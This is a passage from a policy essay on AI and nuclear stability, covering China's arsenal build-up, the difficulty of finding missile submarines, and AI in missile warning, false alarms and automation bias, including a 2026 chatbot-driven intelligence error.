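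Chinese officials and officers disagree on whether launch on warning is compatible with China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The 2013 textbook says it is. Fu Cong, a former head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said it would break the promise and urged all nuclear states to give up the practice. Ding and Jiang warn that it could lead to a launch by mistake. If fear of detection pushes China towards launch on warning, an American detection system could make an accidental war more likely even if it never found a launcher.

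### Submarines, mobile missiles and China's own AI

Putting more missiles at sea is a more direct response to the danger that launchers on land will be found. In July 2026 China test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) counts this as China's third missile test in the Pacific, after one in the 1980s and another in 2024, and says that it highlighted uncertainty about China's motives. Submarines may also be a mark of great-power status. China showed its land, sea and air missiles together for the first time at a military parade in September 2025, which suggests that concealment is not its only concern. Chinese researchers worry that AI will expose submarines too.

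Ding and Jiang say China is responding to the American threat by making its missiles more mobile, harder to intercept and better hidden. One of their examples is the DF-41, a mobile missile that can carry several warheads. But the Chinese television report they cite is from 2017 and already describes successful test flights, so China must have begun developing the missile well before AI became a serious concern.

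China is developing its own military AI, and its armed forces are trying to acquire the same detection capability that Chinese researchers fear from the United States. According to Saalman, a state-owned missile company began working in 2015 on recognising targets with neural networks and combining data from several radars. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) lists early warning, command, and the tracking of moving objects among the military's interests. It also cites a study which found that China has placed sensors in the oceans and in space with the eventual aim of tracking American submarines.

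China would probably do most of this work even if it did not fear for its nuclear missiles, because its armed forces want AI for conventional war and expect it to decide their competition with the United States. China is also testing AI that helps missiles evade defences, but this counters interception rather than detection. The clearest link to survivability is early warning. China Brief argues that launch on warning gives Beijing more reason to use AI, because people would struggle to process so much data in time. Ding and Jiang hope that AI could give leaders more time to decide and reduce the risk of misjudgement.

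### Other explanations for the build-up

American missile defence is probably a main cause of the build-up. If defences can stop a few dozen missiles, a state that expects only a few dozen of its own to survive a first strike needs more. *Raising the Minimum* (Goldstein, 2022) attributes the build-up at least partly to missile defence, American nuclear doctrine and the rapid decline in relations with China. Donald Trump's plan for a much larger defence system, the Golden Dome, gives China another reason to keep building, though he announced it in January 2025, years after work on the silos began.

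Other explanations for China's nuclear build-up put less weight on the survival of its arsenal. Brown, who told The New York Times about the fear of AI, had argued in 2021 that China wanted to deter foreign intervention in a war over Taiwan and to have more freedom to act in one. Researchers at the Livermore laboratory's Center for Global Security Research see the build-up as part of Xi's effort to make China a dominant world power. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment thinks that Xi's reliance on a small, loyal circle has weakened debate about nuclear policy and made rapid expansion easier.

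These explanations are compatible, but they imply different end points. If China is building for survival, it could stop once enough of its force would survive an attack. Zhang points out that China did this in the 1980s, when it stopped building up its force and producing fissile material once it could retaliate against Soviet cities. A force built for status might keep growing until it matched the American one. Cheng thinks China is probably not aiming for parity, but notes that a Chinese military textbook dropped its references to limits on nuclear forces between its 2017 and 2020 editions.

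### Should the United States hold Chinese missiles at risk?

Zhao (2026) writes in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* that Washington regards limiting the damage from a Chinese attack as a rational aim that its superior forces make possible. American strategists also expect that if China were losing a conventional war, it might threaten to use nuclear weapons to make the United States back down. China might be less willing to make such a threat if it thought its missiles could be found and destroyed first.

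One argument is that the threat of an American first strike encourages China to build the weapons that would make such a strike harder to carry out. Zhao describes this as a security dilemma, in which each side's attempts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. Beijing sees American talk of limiting damage as proof that Washington is preparing to fight a nuclear war. If the United States could destroy 90 per cent of China's warheads in a first strike, for example, 29 of the 290 China had in 2019 would have survived. The same strike would leave 62 today and 100 once China has 1,000. To leave only 29 of those 1,000, the United States would have to destroy about 97 per cent.

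How much American restraint would achieve depends on how much China would have built anyway. Zhang thinks the size of the build-up will depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons Washington buys. If so, restraint could save both sides a lot of money and reduce the danger to both. It would achieve much less if Xi mainly wants status or more freedom to act against Taiwan. The 1980s support Zhang's view, but China was much poorer then and had different leaders.

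### Telling a response to AI from a build-up already under way

The Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* cautions that the visible changes do not clearly show what kind of arsenal China wants or why. One reason is that most of these changes would help China against more than one American capability.

| Step | Would it help if AI could find launchers? | Would it help against missile defence? |
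|---|---|---|
| More warheads | Yes, the surviving missiles could do more damage | Yes, there would be more to intercept |
| Silos | Yes, if they launch in time or use up American warheads | Yes, if more missiles get off the ground |
| Launch on warning | Yes | Yes |
| More missile submarines | Yes, unless AI can find them too | Only by adding missiles |
| Decoy launchers, false signals and jamming of satellites | Yes | Not directly |

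Decoys, false signals and jamming would be much better evidence that China fears detection than another silo field would. So would changes in how launchers operate, such as shorter trips, less regular routes or more time in tunnels. These measures would not show that China is worried about AI in particular, since they would also help against human analysts with better satellites. Measures designed to fool software, such as patterns that make a neural network mistake a launcher for a lorry, would be stronger evidence of that worry, but outsiders would be less likely to notice them if they worked well.

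Timing could also help identify the cause. If China changed its plans soon after the 2026 war in Iran, where American forces used AI to choose targets on a large scale, that would suggest it was responding to AI, while a new burst of building after progress on the Golden Dome would suggest it was responding to missile defence. If construction continued at the pace set a decade ago, neither would look like a major cause.

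Cheng reports doubts about how much nuclear experts influence Xi's decisions, so more Chinese articles about AI would reveal little about why China is building up its arsenal. Records of what Xi's advisers said before he approved the new force would be far more useful. But CSIS's *China's Expanding Nuclear Capabilities* notes that China has never officially explained the buildup.

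## Finding ballistic missile submarines

Mass detection is less likely to expose ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) than any other part of a nuclear force. An SSBN is about 170 metres long, far bigger than any mobile launcher, but it can spend months underwater, where cameras and radar are nearly useless. An attacker would also have to find almost all of them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one would probably spoil any victory.

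### Sound in the sea

Navies send orders to submarines by very low frequency radio, one of the few kinds that penetrate seawater, but it reaches only tens of metres down. Low-frequency sound travels much further, so navies hunt submarines mostly by listening for them.

In the deep ocean, the warm layer near the surface and the denser water below can trap sound between them and carry it for hundreds of miles. Pimpale's blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes how the United States used this effect in the Cold War with SOSUS, a network of seabed microphones between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Soviet submarines had to pass through that gap to bring their missiles within range of America. Shallow seas have no such channel, and how sound travels there depends heavily on the shape and material of the seabed.

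Submarines have since become much quieter because builders isolate the machinery from the hull and use low-noise propellers. Stefanick (2025) notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009.

The sea is noisy, and the noise level keeps changing. In the deep central part of the South China Sea, background noise can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, north of Russia, shipping has recently increased it about tenfold per decade. Changes this large can easily outweigh the gains from better software. If sound spread evenly in all directions, a 100-fold rise in noise would cut a microphone's range to a tenth, while an algorithm that detected signals half as strong would extend it by only about 40 per cent.

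### What each kind of sensor can reach

Passive sonar listens for submarines without emitting sound. Stefanick cites a Chinese naval study of the Miyako Strait, between two of Japan's southern islands. The study estimated that microphones towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres and a fast one at 3 to 49 kilometres. A long array on the seabed would detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 kilometres and a fast one at 50 to 90 kilometres. The figures for slow submarines matter more because a missile submarine on patrol has no reason to move fast.

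Neural networks can help separate a faint engine sound from background noise and identify its source. But published networks still perform worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise. The most successful systems combine AI with models of ocean physics. False alarms are as much of a problem as on land, because a sensor searching a large, noisy area makes thousands or millions of detection decisions an hour.

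Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can detect even a silent submarine. One type has a range of 3.5 to 5 kilometres in the Yellow Sea, while Pimpale gives 50 to 100 kilometres for powerful low-frequency systems. But the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much further away and avoid it. Placing the receivers away from the transmitter helps, because they make no noise and the submarine cannot tell where they are. AI could help to plan the pulses and to distinguish a submarine's echo from a rock's, but it cannot stop the submarine from hearing a loud pulse.

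A steel hull also disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, though the effect falls with the cube of distance. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an ordinary magnetometer could detect an SSBN with low magnetism at a few hundred metres. A quantum sensor 1,000 times as sensitive would reach only ten times as far, and the theoretical limit on range might be about 10 kilometres. Software can cancel some of the natural variation in the field, but even if this doubled the effective sensitivity, the range would grow by only 26 per cent. The submarine's navy could also release hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys. Gravity sensors work at a few hundred metres at best, and electric-field sensors at tens of metres.

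Wakes are more promising for searching the whole ocean, because aircraft and satellites can look for them. A moving submarine leaves turbulence and internal waves, and some of these effects can reach the surface and show up on radar. Depth, low speed and strong wind all hide them. AI may get much better at telling faint submarine wakes from ship wakes, but it cannot detect a wake that has no effect at the surface.

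Lasers can reach about 200 metres below the surface, according to Pimpale. But cloud blocks them, and cloud cover over the Taiwan Strait varies between 50 and nearly 80 per cent. An attacker waiting for clear skies would need them over every submarine at once. Stefanick adds that any object 10 metres across would produce a false contact, and some whales are presumably that large.

AI probably helps most with fixed seabed arrays. They record the same stretch of sea for years, so an algorithm can learn the normal background noise there. They are best suited to straits, although the number needed depends heavily on their detection range. Two arrays could span the 250-kilometre-wide Miyako Strait if each detected submarines at 63 kilometres, but it would take 25 if the range fell to 5 kilometres. Arrays also depend on vulnerable cables. In 2021 a Norwegian surveillance network lost some of its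 cables in unexplained circumstances.

Uncrewed underwater vehicles could carry sensors to places fixed arrays cannot reach. AI can steer them, divide up the search and combine their findings, but it cannot give them much more energy. According to a Chinese study, one large American model, fitted with a new power source, could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, which would take about 12 days. An SSBN can stay at sea for months. Vehicles that work together also have to communicate, and a sound signal loud enough to carry 10 kilometres could reveal their position.

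The American defence research agency DARPA finished in-water testing of a long-range vehicle called Manta Ray in 2024, and Fetter and Sankaran think it could one day track submarines. A nuclear reactor would solve the energy problem, but the vehicle would then need to be quieted like a modern submarine and would cost nearly as much as one.

Combining different sensors helps rule out false alarms at sea, as it does on land. But a magnetometer has to be within a few kilometres of a submarine to detect it, so combining sensors works best once another method has narrowed the search.

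### How many vehicles an ocean search would need

Suppose a state wants to search every part of the ocean from which American submarines could hit Russia. Fetter and Sankaran put this area at almost 300 million square kilometres, which is most of the world's ocean. Each vehicle detects any submarine within *r* kilometres and travels at *v* kilometres an hour. Watching the whole area *A* at once would take about

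*A* / (π*r*²)

vehicles, ignoring overlap, and passing over all of it once a day would take

*A* / (2*r* × 24*v*)

Fetter and Sankaran assume a radius of 5 kilometres and a speed of 12 kilometres an hour. The table also shows what happens if the radius is ten times smaller or larger, and gives results for an area of 3 million square kilometres, Stefanick's rough figure for the home waters where either Russian or Chinese SSBNs patrol.

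| Detection radius | Ocean, watched constantly | Ocean, searched daily | Home waters, watched constantly | Home waters, searched daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 380 million | 1 million | 3.8 million | 10,000 |
| 5 km | 3.8 million | 100,000 | 38,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 km | 38,000 | 10,000 | 380 | 100 |

Detection radius has the largest effect on the number of vehicles needed. A tenfold increase cuts the fleet needed for constant watch by a factor of 100, while the vehicles' speed has no effect. For a daily search, speed and radius matter equally, but an underwater vehicle gains little by speeding up because it makes more noise and detects less. The ranges of different sensors, by contrast, vary more than a hundredfold. Aerial drones could fly at 120 kilometres an hour. With the same detection radius, this would cut the fleet needed for a daily search from 100,000 to 10,000, which is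 still about the number of airliners in flight at any moment.

Allowing for missed detections, false alarms and vehicles away for recharging would raise these numbers. But American submarines probably do not use the whole area, so the search might not need to cover all of it. Stefanick describes their patrol areas as tens of millions of square kilometres, which would divide the ocean figures by about ten.

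Searching once a day would also be too infrequent to support an attack. A submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere within about 220 kilometres a day after its last sighting, an area of about 155,000 square kilometres. According to Pimpale, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge can destroy an SSBN within about 3.6 kilometres. Covering the whole area would take nearly 3,800 such charges, compared with about seven if the sighting were an hour old.

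Stefanick worked through a smaller search, with ten American attack submarines (which hunt ships and other submarines) looking for five SSBNs in 3 million square kilometres of home waters. The assumptions are generous. The hunters know which fifth of the area each SSBN is in, detect it at 10 kilometres, travel at 10 kilometres an hour and meet no resistance. Two hunters in each zone sweep 400 square kilometres an hour, so they would find a stationary SSBN within 63 days. A moving one can wander into water they have already searched, and the chance of finding it within *t* days is roughly

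1 − *e*^(−*t*/63)

The chance of finding a given submarine is about 62 per cent after 60 days and 95 per cent after 180. The chance of finding all five is about 10 per cent after 60 days and 77 per cent after 180. If the detection range were 3 kilometres instead of 10, which is well within the Chinese estimates for a slow submarine, each search would take more than three times as long.

### The argument over transparent oceans

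The fear that a breakthrough will expose submarines is decades old. The Strategist's *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology* describes fits of "transparent oceans anxiety" among Western arms control writers in the 1970s and 1980s. It calls the fear partly unfalsifiable, presumably because nobody can prove that a breakthrough isn't coming.

*Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 Australian National University study by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, concludes that the oceans are at least likely to become transparent by the 2050s in most circumstances, and very likely to from some perspectives. It predicts that countermeasures would lower the probability only from "very likely" to "likely". It also predicts that straits and other chokepoints will matter less, because submarines would be detectable almost anywhere.

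Their probabilities come from Intelfuze, a program that intelligence analysts use when data are poor or speculative. They considered broad areas of science instead of particular sensors, which is reasonable for a forecast 30 years ahead. But this makes their conclusion hard to test with a calculation like the one above, which depends entirely on how far away a sensor can detect a submarine.

Stefanick expects SSBNs to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond, mainly because the side protecting them can use the same technology more easily. Sensors are much cheaper to install near one's own coast than across a distant ocean. AI can also generate convincing false signals, although a recording of a submarine played through an underwater loudspeaker already makes a decent decoy. Stefanick has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, but the article had to pass a Pentagon security review,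 so it could not include measurements of how well secret sensors perform, which would probably settle more of the argument than anything published.

Stefanick's 20-year forecast ends in about 2045 and the Australian prediction is for the 2050s, so both could be right. However, submarines that enter service in the 2030s should still be at sea in the 2050s, so a government buying them now has to consider the later prediction.

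pimpale thinks the change could come suddenly. Much of the work on wakes, signal processing and sensor fusion is software, which AI could speed up a great deal. New satellites might take a year or two, but a new class of submarine would take at least five to seven, leaving the other side with boats designed to evade older sensors. A state might even hide radar satellites in a communications network.

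This underrates countermeasures that don't require a new submarine. Crews can sail deeper and more slowly, and navies can deploy decoys or jam radar satellites. The hunters' advantage would probably be smaller and shorter-lived than the difference in building times suggests, unless AI far better than human researchers found a way around those countermeasures too.

Announcements of progress are weak evidence for either side. The Guardian describes a stream of claims about sonar networks, quantum sensors and satellites, most from China and many speculative. It also suggests that the oceans may become only partly transparent. That fits the physics, since straits and shallow seas could become much more transparent while the deep ocean stays mostly opaque.

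### Following a submarine out of port

An attacker can avoid the search by waiting outside a port and following each SSBN as it leaves. Every patrol starts from a known base, where satellites can detect the submarine on the surface. The attacker then only has to stay close, so a detection radius of a few kilometres may be enough. American submarines trailed Soviet submarines this way during the Cold War. David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that the Americans could "do a body count and know exactly where they were".

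The United States would find it harder to follow submarines today than it did during the Cold War. Following one takes at least one attack submarine for the whole patrol, and the United States had 50 of these in 2022, down from 96 in 1985. Passive sonar normally gives only the direction of a sound, so the hunter has to manoeuvre to work out the distance. To do this, it must be quieter than its target and preferably faster. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain the acoustic advantage it had over the Soviet Union.

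James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the navy should follow every Chinese SSBN on patrol, since it could not be confident of finding them once a crisis began. But American attack submarines would then have many other jobs, such as protecting aircraft carriers and stopping an invasion of Taiwan.

The SSBN's own navy can also check for followers, a practice known as delousing. The SSBN deliberately passes over friendly sensors, and a submarine trailing it has to follow it into their range. The navy can then search a small area at a known time instead of a whole sea.

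Uncrewed vehicles could take over some of the waiting outside ports, but they lack the endurance to follow an SSBN for long. Each would have to hand over the tracking to another vehicle, and nobody would know in advance where. Stefanick calculates that vehicles able to signal each other over 10 kilometres would have to wait at about 100,000 points across 10 million square kilometres.

### Defended home waters and the open ocean

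Russia and China keep most of their SSBNs in nearby seas that they can defend, known as bastions. Russia probably uses the Barents Sea, the Kara Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, and China probably uses the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea. Both countries have reason to do this, because their routes to the open ocean pass near American allies and their submarines are probably easier to detect than American ones.

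A hunter has less water to search in a bastion but is in much more danger. Air defences and warships would keep out most American aircraft and surface ships. The defender can use active sonar freely to search for intruders, lay mines and send out decoys such as Russia's Surrogat, an uncrewed vehicle that imitates a submarine and has an advertised range of more than 1,400 kilometres. If, for illustration, an intruder has a 1 per cent chance each day of finding an SSBN and the defender has a 3 per cent chance each day of finding the intruder, the defender will succeed first about three times in four.

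AI probably helps the defender more than an intruder in these waters. The defender can train models on long recordings from its own fixed sensors, and it knows which sounds came from its own submarines. An intruder can train only on what it collects in secret.

American, British and French SSBNs can go straight into the open ocean, where they rely on the size of the area for protection instead of an escort. This frees warships for other work but leaves the submarines particularly vulnerable to any sensor that could search the whole ocean from orbit. A few extra sensors in a strait would matter much less, because these submarines don't need to pass through one.

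Having more boats at sea also makes it harder to find them all. In Stefanick's search, the hunters had a 62 per cent chance of finding any particular SSBN within 60 days but only a 10 per cent chance of finding all five. A country with one boat on patrol, as Britain may have at times, gets none of that extra protection. The boat has a vast ocean to hide in, but a single hunter that followed it out of port could put all the country's deployed missiles at risk.

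### Closing patrol areas to submarine hunters

Governments could also agree not to hunt each other's SSBNs. Arms control advocates have proposed sanctuaries, which are patrol areas closed to the other side's anti-submarine forces.

Sanctuaries would be most useful in a conventional war. Chinese attack submarines operate in some of the same waters as Chinese SSBNs, so an American force hunting attack submarines might sink an SSBN, or convince Beijing that an attack on its nuclear weapons had begun. Stefanick quotes David Logan, an expert on China's nuclear forces, who suggests that the United States might limit anti-submarine operations against Chinese SSBNs to make nuclear use less likely, though he accepts that this could mean giving up some conventional advantages.

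Those advantages could be large, because a war over Taiwan would involve some of the same seas and China's attack submarines could shelter in a closed area between operations. The United States would get little in return, because its own SSBNs are already very hard to find. Closing much of the South China Sea might also look like accepting China's claims there.

Some American officers have wanted to threaten SSBNs deliberately. Under the navy's published strategy of 1986, American attack submarines would hunt Soviet SSBNs throughout a war. Harry Harris, then the American commander in the Pacific, said in 2018 that China's SSBNs gave it a capability "that must be countered", though he may have had missile defence in mind. To those who want to limit the damage from a Chinese attack, a sanctuary for China's SSBNs protects the missiles that the United States should be trying to destroy.

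Compliance with a sanctuary would be hard to check because attack submarines hide about as well as SSBNs do. China would need good seabed sensors to know that no American submarine was inside the closed area. Those sensors would already be protecting its SSBNs, so it would have less need for the sanctuary.

An attacker would still gain little by breaking the agreement at the start of a crisis, provided the closed area reached all the way to the ports. Its submarines would first have to search for the SSBNs, and even on Stefanick's generous assumptions they would have only about a one-in-ten chance of finding five within two months. The agreement would mainly rule out following SSBNs from port in peacetime, the one method that might let an attacker destroy them all quickly. Monitors could concentrate on the approaches to a few harbours, which are much easier to watch than a whole sea.

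## AI in missile warning and the problem of false alarms

A missile in flight is much easier to detect than a launcher in a forest or a submarine in deep water. Missile warning is still difficult because every alarm of a nuclear attack so far has been false, and officers have only minutes to work out whether a new one is real.

### From launch to decision

American infrared satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres up and watch for the heat of rocket engines. They usually detect a large missile within about a minute, once it has climbed above any cloud. The engines burn for three to five minutes, long enough for computers to estimate what kind of missile it is and roughly where it is going. When the engines stop, the exhaust disappears, and there is a gap in tracking until radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and northern England detect the warheads coming over the horizon.

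Officers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that assesses attacks on North America, have about three minutes after the first data arrive to report how confident they are that an attack is under way. They check whether the sensors are working and whether the data match a known test or space launch. If they cannot rule out an attack, senior commanders hold a conference call with the president, who alone can order a nuclear launch.

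For a missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive from Russia, the approximate timings are these:

| Step | Minutes after launch | Could AI make it faster? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the exhaust | 1 | No, the missile has to clear the clouds |
| Officers give a first assessment | 4 | Yes, by a minute or two |
| Radars detect the warheads | 10 | No, the warheads have to clear the horizon |
| The president decides | 10 to 25 | Only by giving a clearer picture sooner |
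| Crews receive the order and launch | 25 to 30 | Hardly at all |

Fetter and Sankaran calculated that the president would have roughly 14 minutes to decide how to respond to an attack on Minot. A missile from a submarine closer to the coast might have a total flight time of only 14 minutes. Detecting and assessing the attack and launching US missiles would take about nine of those minutes, leaving the president perhaps five to decide, possibly without radar confirmation.

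### Where AI is already in use

American warning systems are semi-automated, as Agahi explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). Software detects and tracks possible launches, and human operators interpret the results. In 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to distinguish missiles from other objects by their speed, shape and altitude. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

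Agahi describes two other possible uses. Software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of earlier ones, or look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. Detecting broken sensors may be more valuable, because technical failures caused several past false alarms and engineers have many examples of equipment failure.

Experts disagree about how far AI has spread into nuclear systems. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces as racing to integrate AI into nuclear command. But Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, think nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which mostly wants AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The nuclear use they mention is protecting command networks from cyberattack. In September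 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its nuclear command systems. That seems inconsistent with Northrop Grumman's software for filtering missile tracks, unless such a filter doesn't count as part of a command system.

Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as "nuclear AI". The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command and communication systems, so a general statement about nuclear AI could be true of only a minority of them. A program that discards false tracks is also much less worrying than one that recommends a response.

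Outsiders know less about the use of AI in Russian and Chinese missile warning. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) predicted that Russia, China and the United States would probably all explore nuclear uses of AI. Russia had no working early-warning satellites for much of 2015 and relied on its radars. It has since launched replacements, but there is little public evidence about what software processes their data. China's warning system is newer, so its officers have had less experience of false alarms.

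New satellites may affect warning time more than new software does. Since 2023 the US Space Development Agency has been launching infrared satellites into orbits about 1,000 kilometres up. At its closest, such a satellite is 36 times nearer to a missile than older warning satellites, so the heat reaching it is about 1,300 times stronger. It can therefore follow dimmer objects, such as warheads after the engines have cut out, or hypersonic gliders that fly too low for distant radars to detect. With enough of these satellites, officers could track a missile between engine cut-out and radar detection, which might give a president several more minutes.

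Newer satellites are not a full substitute for radar. Like older satellites, they detect heat, so something that fools the older ones might fool them too. A large group of satellites also produces far more data and more chances for a false alarm, so officers would depend more on the software that combines the data.

### The alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on higher alert, and fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly and learned that none of them had detected a missile. Data simulating an attack had entered the live warning system.

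On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launched from the United States, and then four more. Relations were very bad, as Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that an American attack would begin with hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the new system, and radars showed nothing, though it was too early for them to be much help. He reported a false alarm, and later said that he had been far from certain. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

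In both cases, people rejected the alarm using information it did not contain. The Americans checked the original sensors, and Petrov considered what an attacker would want to do. AI could have helped with the American check, since a program can compare a display with the raw data in less than a second. Petrov's judgement would be harder to automate. Agahi points out that software may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context needed to tell whether it is a threat.

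Human judgement is not always reliable. Petrov's rule could fail against an enemy that fired a few missiles first to destroy the command system, or against North Korea, which might not have hundreds to fire. Two correct decisions are also weak evidence of how often other officers would have decided correctly.

### How much an alert should count

Suppose that the chance of an attack in some period is 1 in 100,000. A warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 periods without one. In ten million such periods there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that an alert is real is therefore

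99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

As in the search for launchers among a million lorries, most alerts are false because the real thing is so rare.

A second sensor of the same quality, with completely independent errors, would confirm 98 of the 99 detected attacks but, on average, only 0.1 of the 1,000 false alarms. If both sensors raise the alarm, the chance of a real attack is 98 in 98.1, or about 99.9 per cent. Requiring both to agree raises the share of attacks missed from 1 to 2 per cent but makes false alarms 10,000 times rarer. This is the argument for the American rule that both satellites and radar must detect an attack.

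The result of this calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption that the two sensors make errors independently. The next table shows how the result changes if the second sensor repeats some of the first one's mistakes, which could happen if a single AI model processes both feeds.

| False alarms that the second sensor repeats | Chance of a real attack if both raise the alarm |
|---|---|
| None, except by chance | 99.9% |
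| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 16% |
| All | 9% |

A shared model could cause such errors in several ways. A software fault or a successful cyberattack would affect both feeds at once. A model trained to combine them might also learn that a radar track usually follows a launch seen by satellite. It could then treat a faint radar echo as a warhead because the satellite had already reported a launch. The officers would see two sensors in agreement, even though the radar had contributed almost nothing.

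More sensors could not have prevented the 1979 alarm, because the false data entered the system after the sensors. The obvious precaution is to have separate programs, written by different teams, judge each feed before the feeds are combined, and to let officers see the original data. This is less efficient than a single model and would probably miss some faint connections between feeds, but the trade-off seems clearly worthwhile for nuclear warning.

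The probability that an alert is real also depends on context. If, for illustration, one real attack in 50 would begin with about five missiles, while nearly all false alarms would show only a few, Petrov's observation cuts that probability from 9 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. In a crisis, by contrast, leaders might already put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100, and the same alert from one sensor would raise it to 99 per cent. Leaders are therefore most likely to believe a false alarm when they are already afraid, which is also when a mistake would do the most harm. A model that took account of political tension would have the same problem, but its output would look more objective than a frightened adviser's judgement.

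The false-alarm rate also means little unless one knows how often the system makes a judgement. A system with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce a false alarm about every 27 years if it made one judgement a day, but about every week if it made one a minute.

### Almost no attacks to learn from

No country has fired a nuclear missile at another, so there are no recordings of the event that is most important for a warning model to recognise. Engineers can train the model on missile tests, space launches and simulations. The wars with Iran also produced recordings of hundreds of missiles fired in combat, but these had shorter ranges and were not part of a huge salvo accompanied by jamming and attacks on satellites, which might start a nuclear war.

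Simulations can fill some of the gap in training data, but a model trained on them learns what its designers think an attack would look like. Such a model would probably have classified the false data of 1979 as an attack with high confidence, because the data came from a simulated attack.

Testing is as difficult as training. To be 95 per cent confident that a system detects at least 99 per cent of attacks, testers would need to see it detect about 300 in a row. To be equally confident that its false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 judgements without a false alarm. At one a day, that would take 82 years, and they would have to start again whenever engineers changed the model significantly. Tests on stored data are much quicker, but they cover only the kinds of cloud, sunlight and equipment failure already recorded, and before 1983 nobody had thought to include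 the reflection that made Petrov's satellite system report a false attack.

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

The closest recent case of a dangerous false alarm involving AI came from intelligence analysis, not missile warning. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. In September, CNN revealed that the report was wrong (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

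Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) details CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which commanders are used to treating as reliable, and sent it out.

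Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely. They discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the operation. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war". CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was commercial, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify the ship's cargo or destination.

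Analysts made such mistakes long before chatbots. In 1993 the United States insisted that another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but an inspection found none. Still, AI probably made the 2026 error easier to make and harder to notice. A badly written report might have prompted questions, but the chatbot's mistake was in the same format as everything else.

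Officials caught the mistake partly because a ship is slow, so they still had time to examine the evidence after the operation had begun. They could also have turned the aircraft round. A president who launched on warning could not correct a mistake in this way, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile.

The report could also have affected nuclear decisions without entering a warning system. If American forces had boarded the ship and China had fired on them, officers watching for Chinese missiles would have had reason to think an attack more likely. Shanahan had warned about errors spreading from one system to another in this way, and proposed requiring anyone who uses generative AI in an assessment supporting nuclear planning to disclose it. A similar rule for ordinary intelligence reports might have exposed the mistake before any aircraft took off.

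### Better checks against automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. It can be deadly even in missile warning on a much smaller scale than nuclear early warning. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system misclassified a returning British Tornado aircraft as a missile. The Patriot's crew had little time to check and fired, killing the Tornado's two airmen.

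This bias can cancel the benefit of better software. In a hypothetical case, a warning system raises ten false alarms a decade and officers reject 99 per cent of them, so they accept about one a century as real. An improved system raises only two a decade, but officers have learned to trust it and reject only 90 per cent. They now accept a false alarm about once every 50 years, twice as often as before, even though the system raises one-fifth as many. The mechanism is plausible because officers who rarely see a false alarm get little practice at recognising one.

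Keeping the software inaccurate is not a remedy, because officers learn to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms and might then miss a real attack. Training can help if officers regularly face realistic alarms, some of them false, and have to explain which evidence they relied on. Showing them where the sensors disagree would probably help more than showing a single high-confidence score.

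AI could still reduce the danger overall. If software completed the routine checks in seconds, officers could spend their three minutes on the questions it cannot answer. The software could also detect a faulty sensor before anyone alerted the president. But leaders might not use the time saved to think. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that AI could speed up decisions until people have to rely on it to keep up. Chinese officers who expect Washington to decide in 90 seconds would presumably want software that is just as fast.

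The Arms Control Association is also concerned that commanders under pressure will choose from a menu of responses generated by an algorithm. That menu might list strikes but leave out telephoning the other side, which could be the best response to a false alarm.

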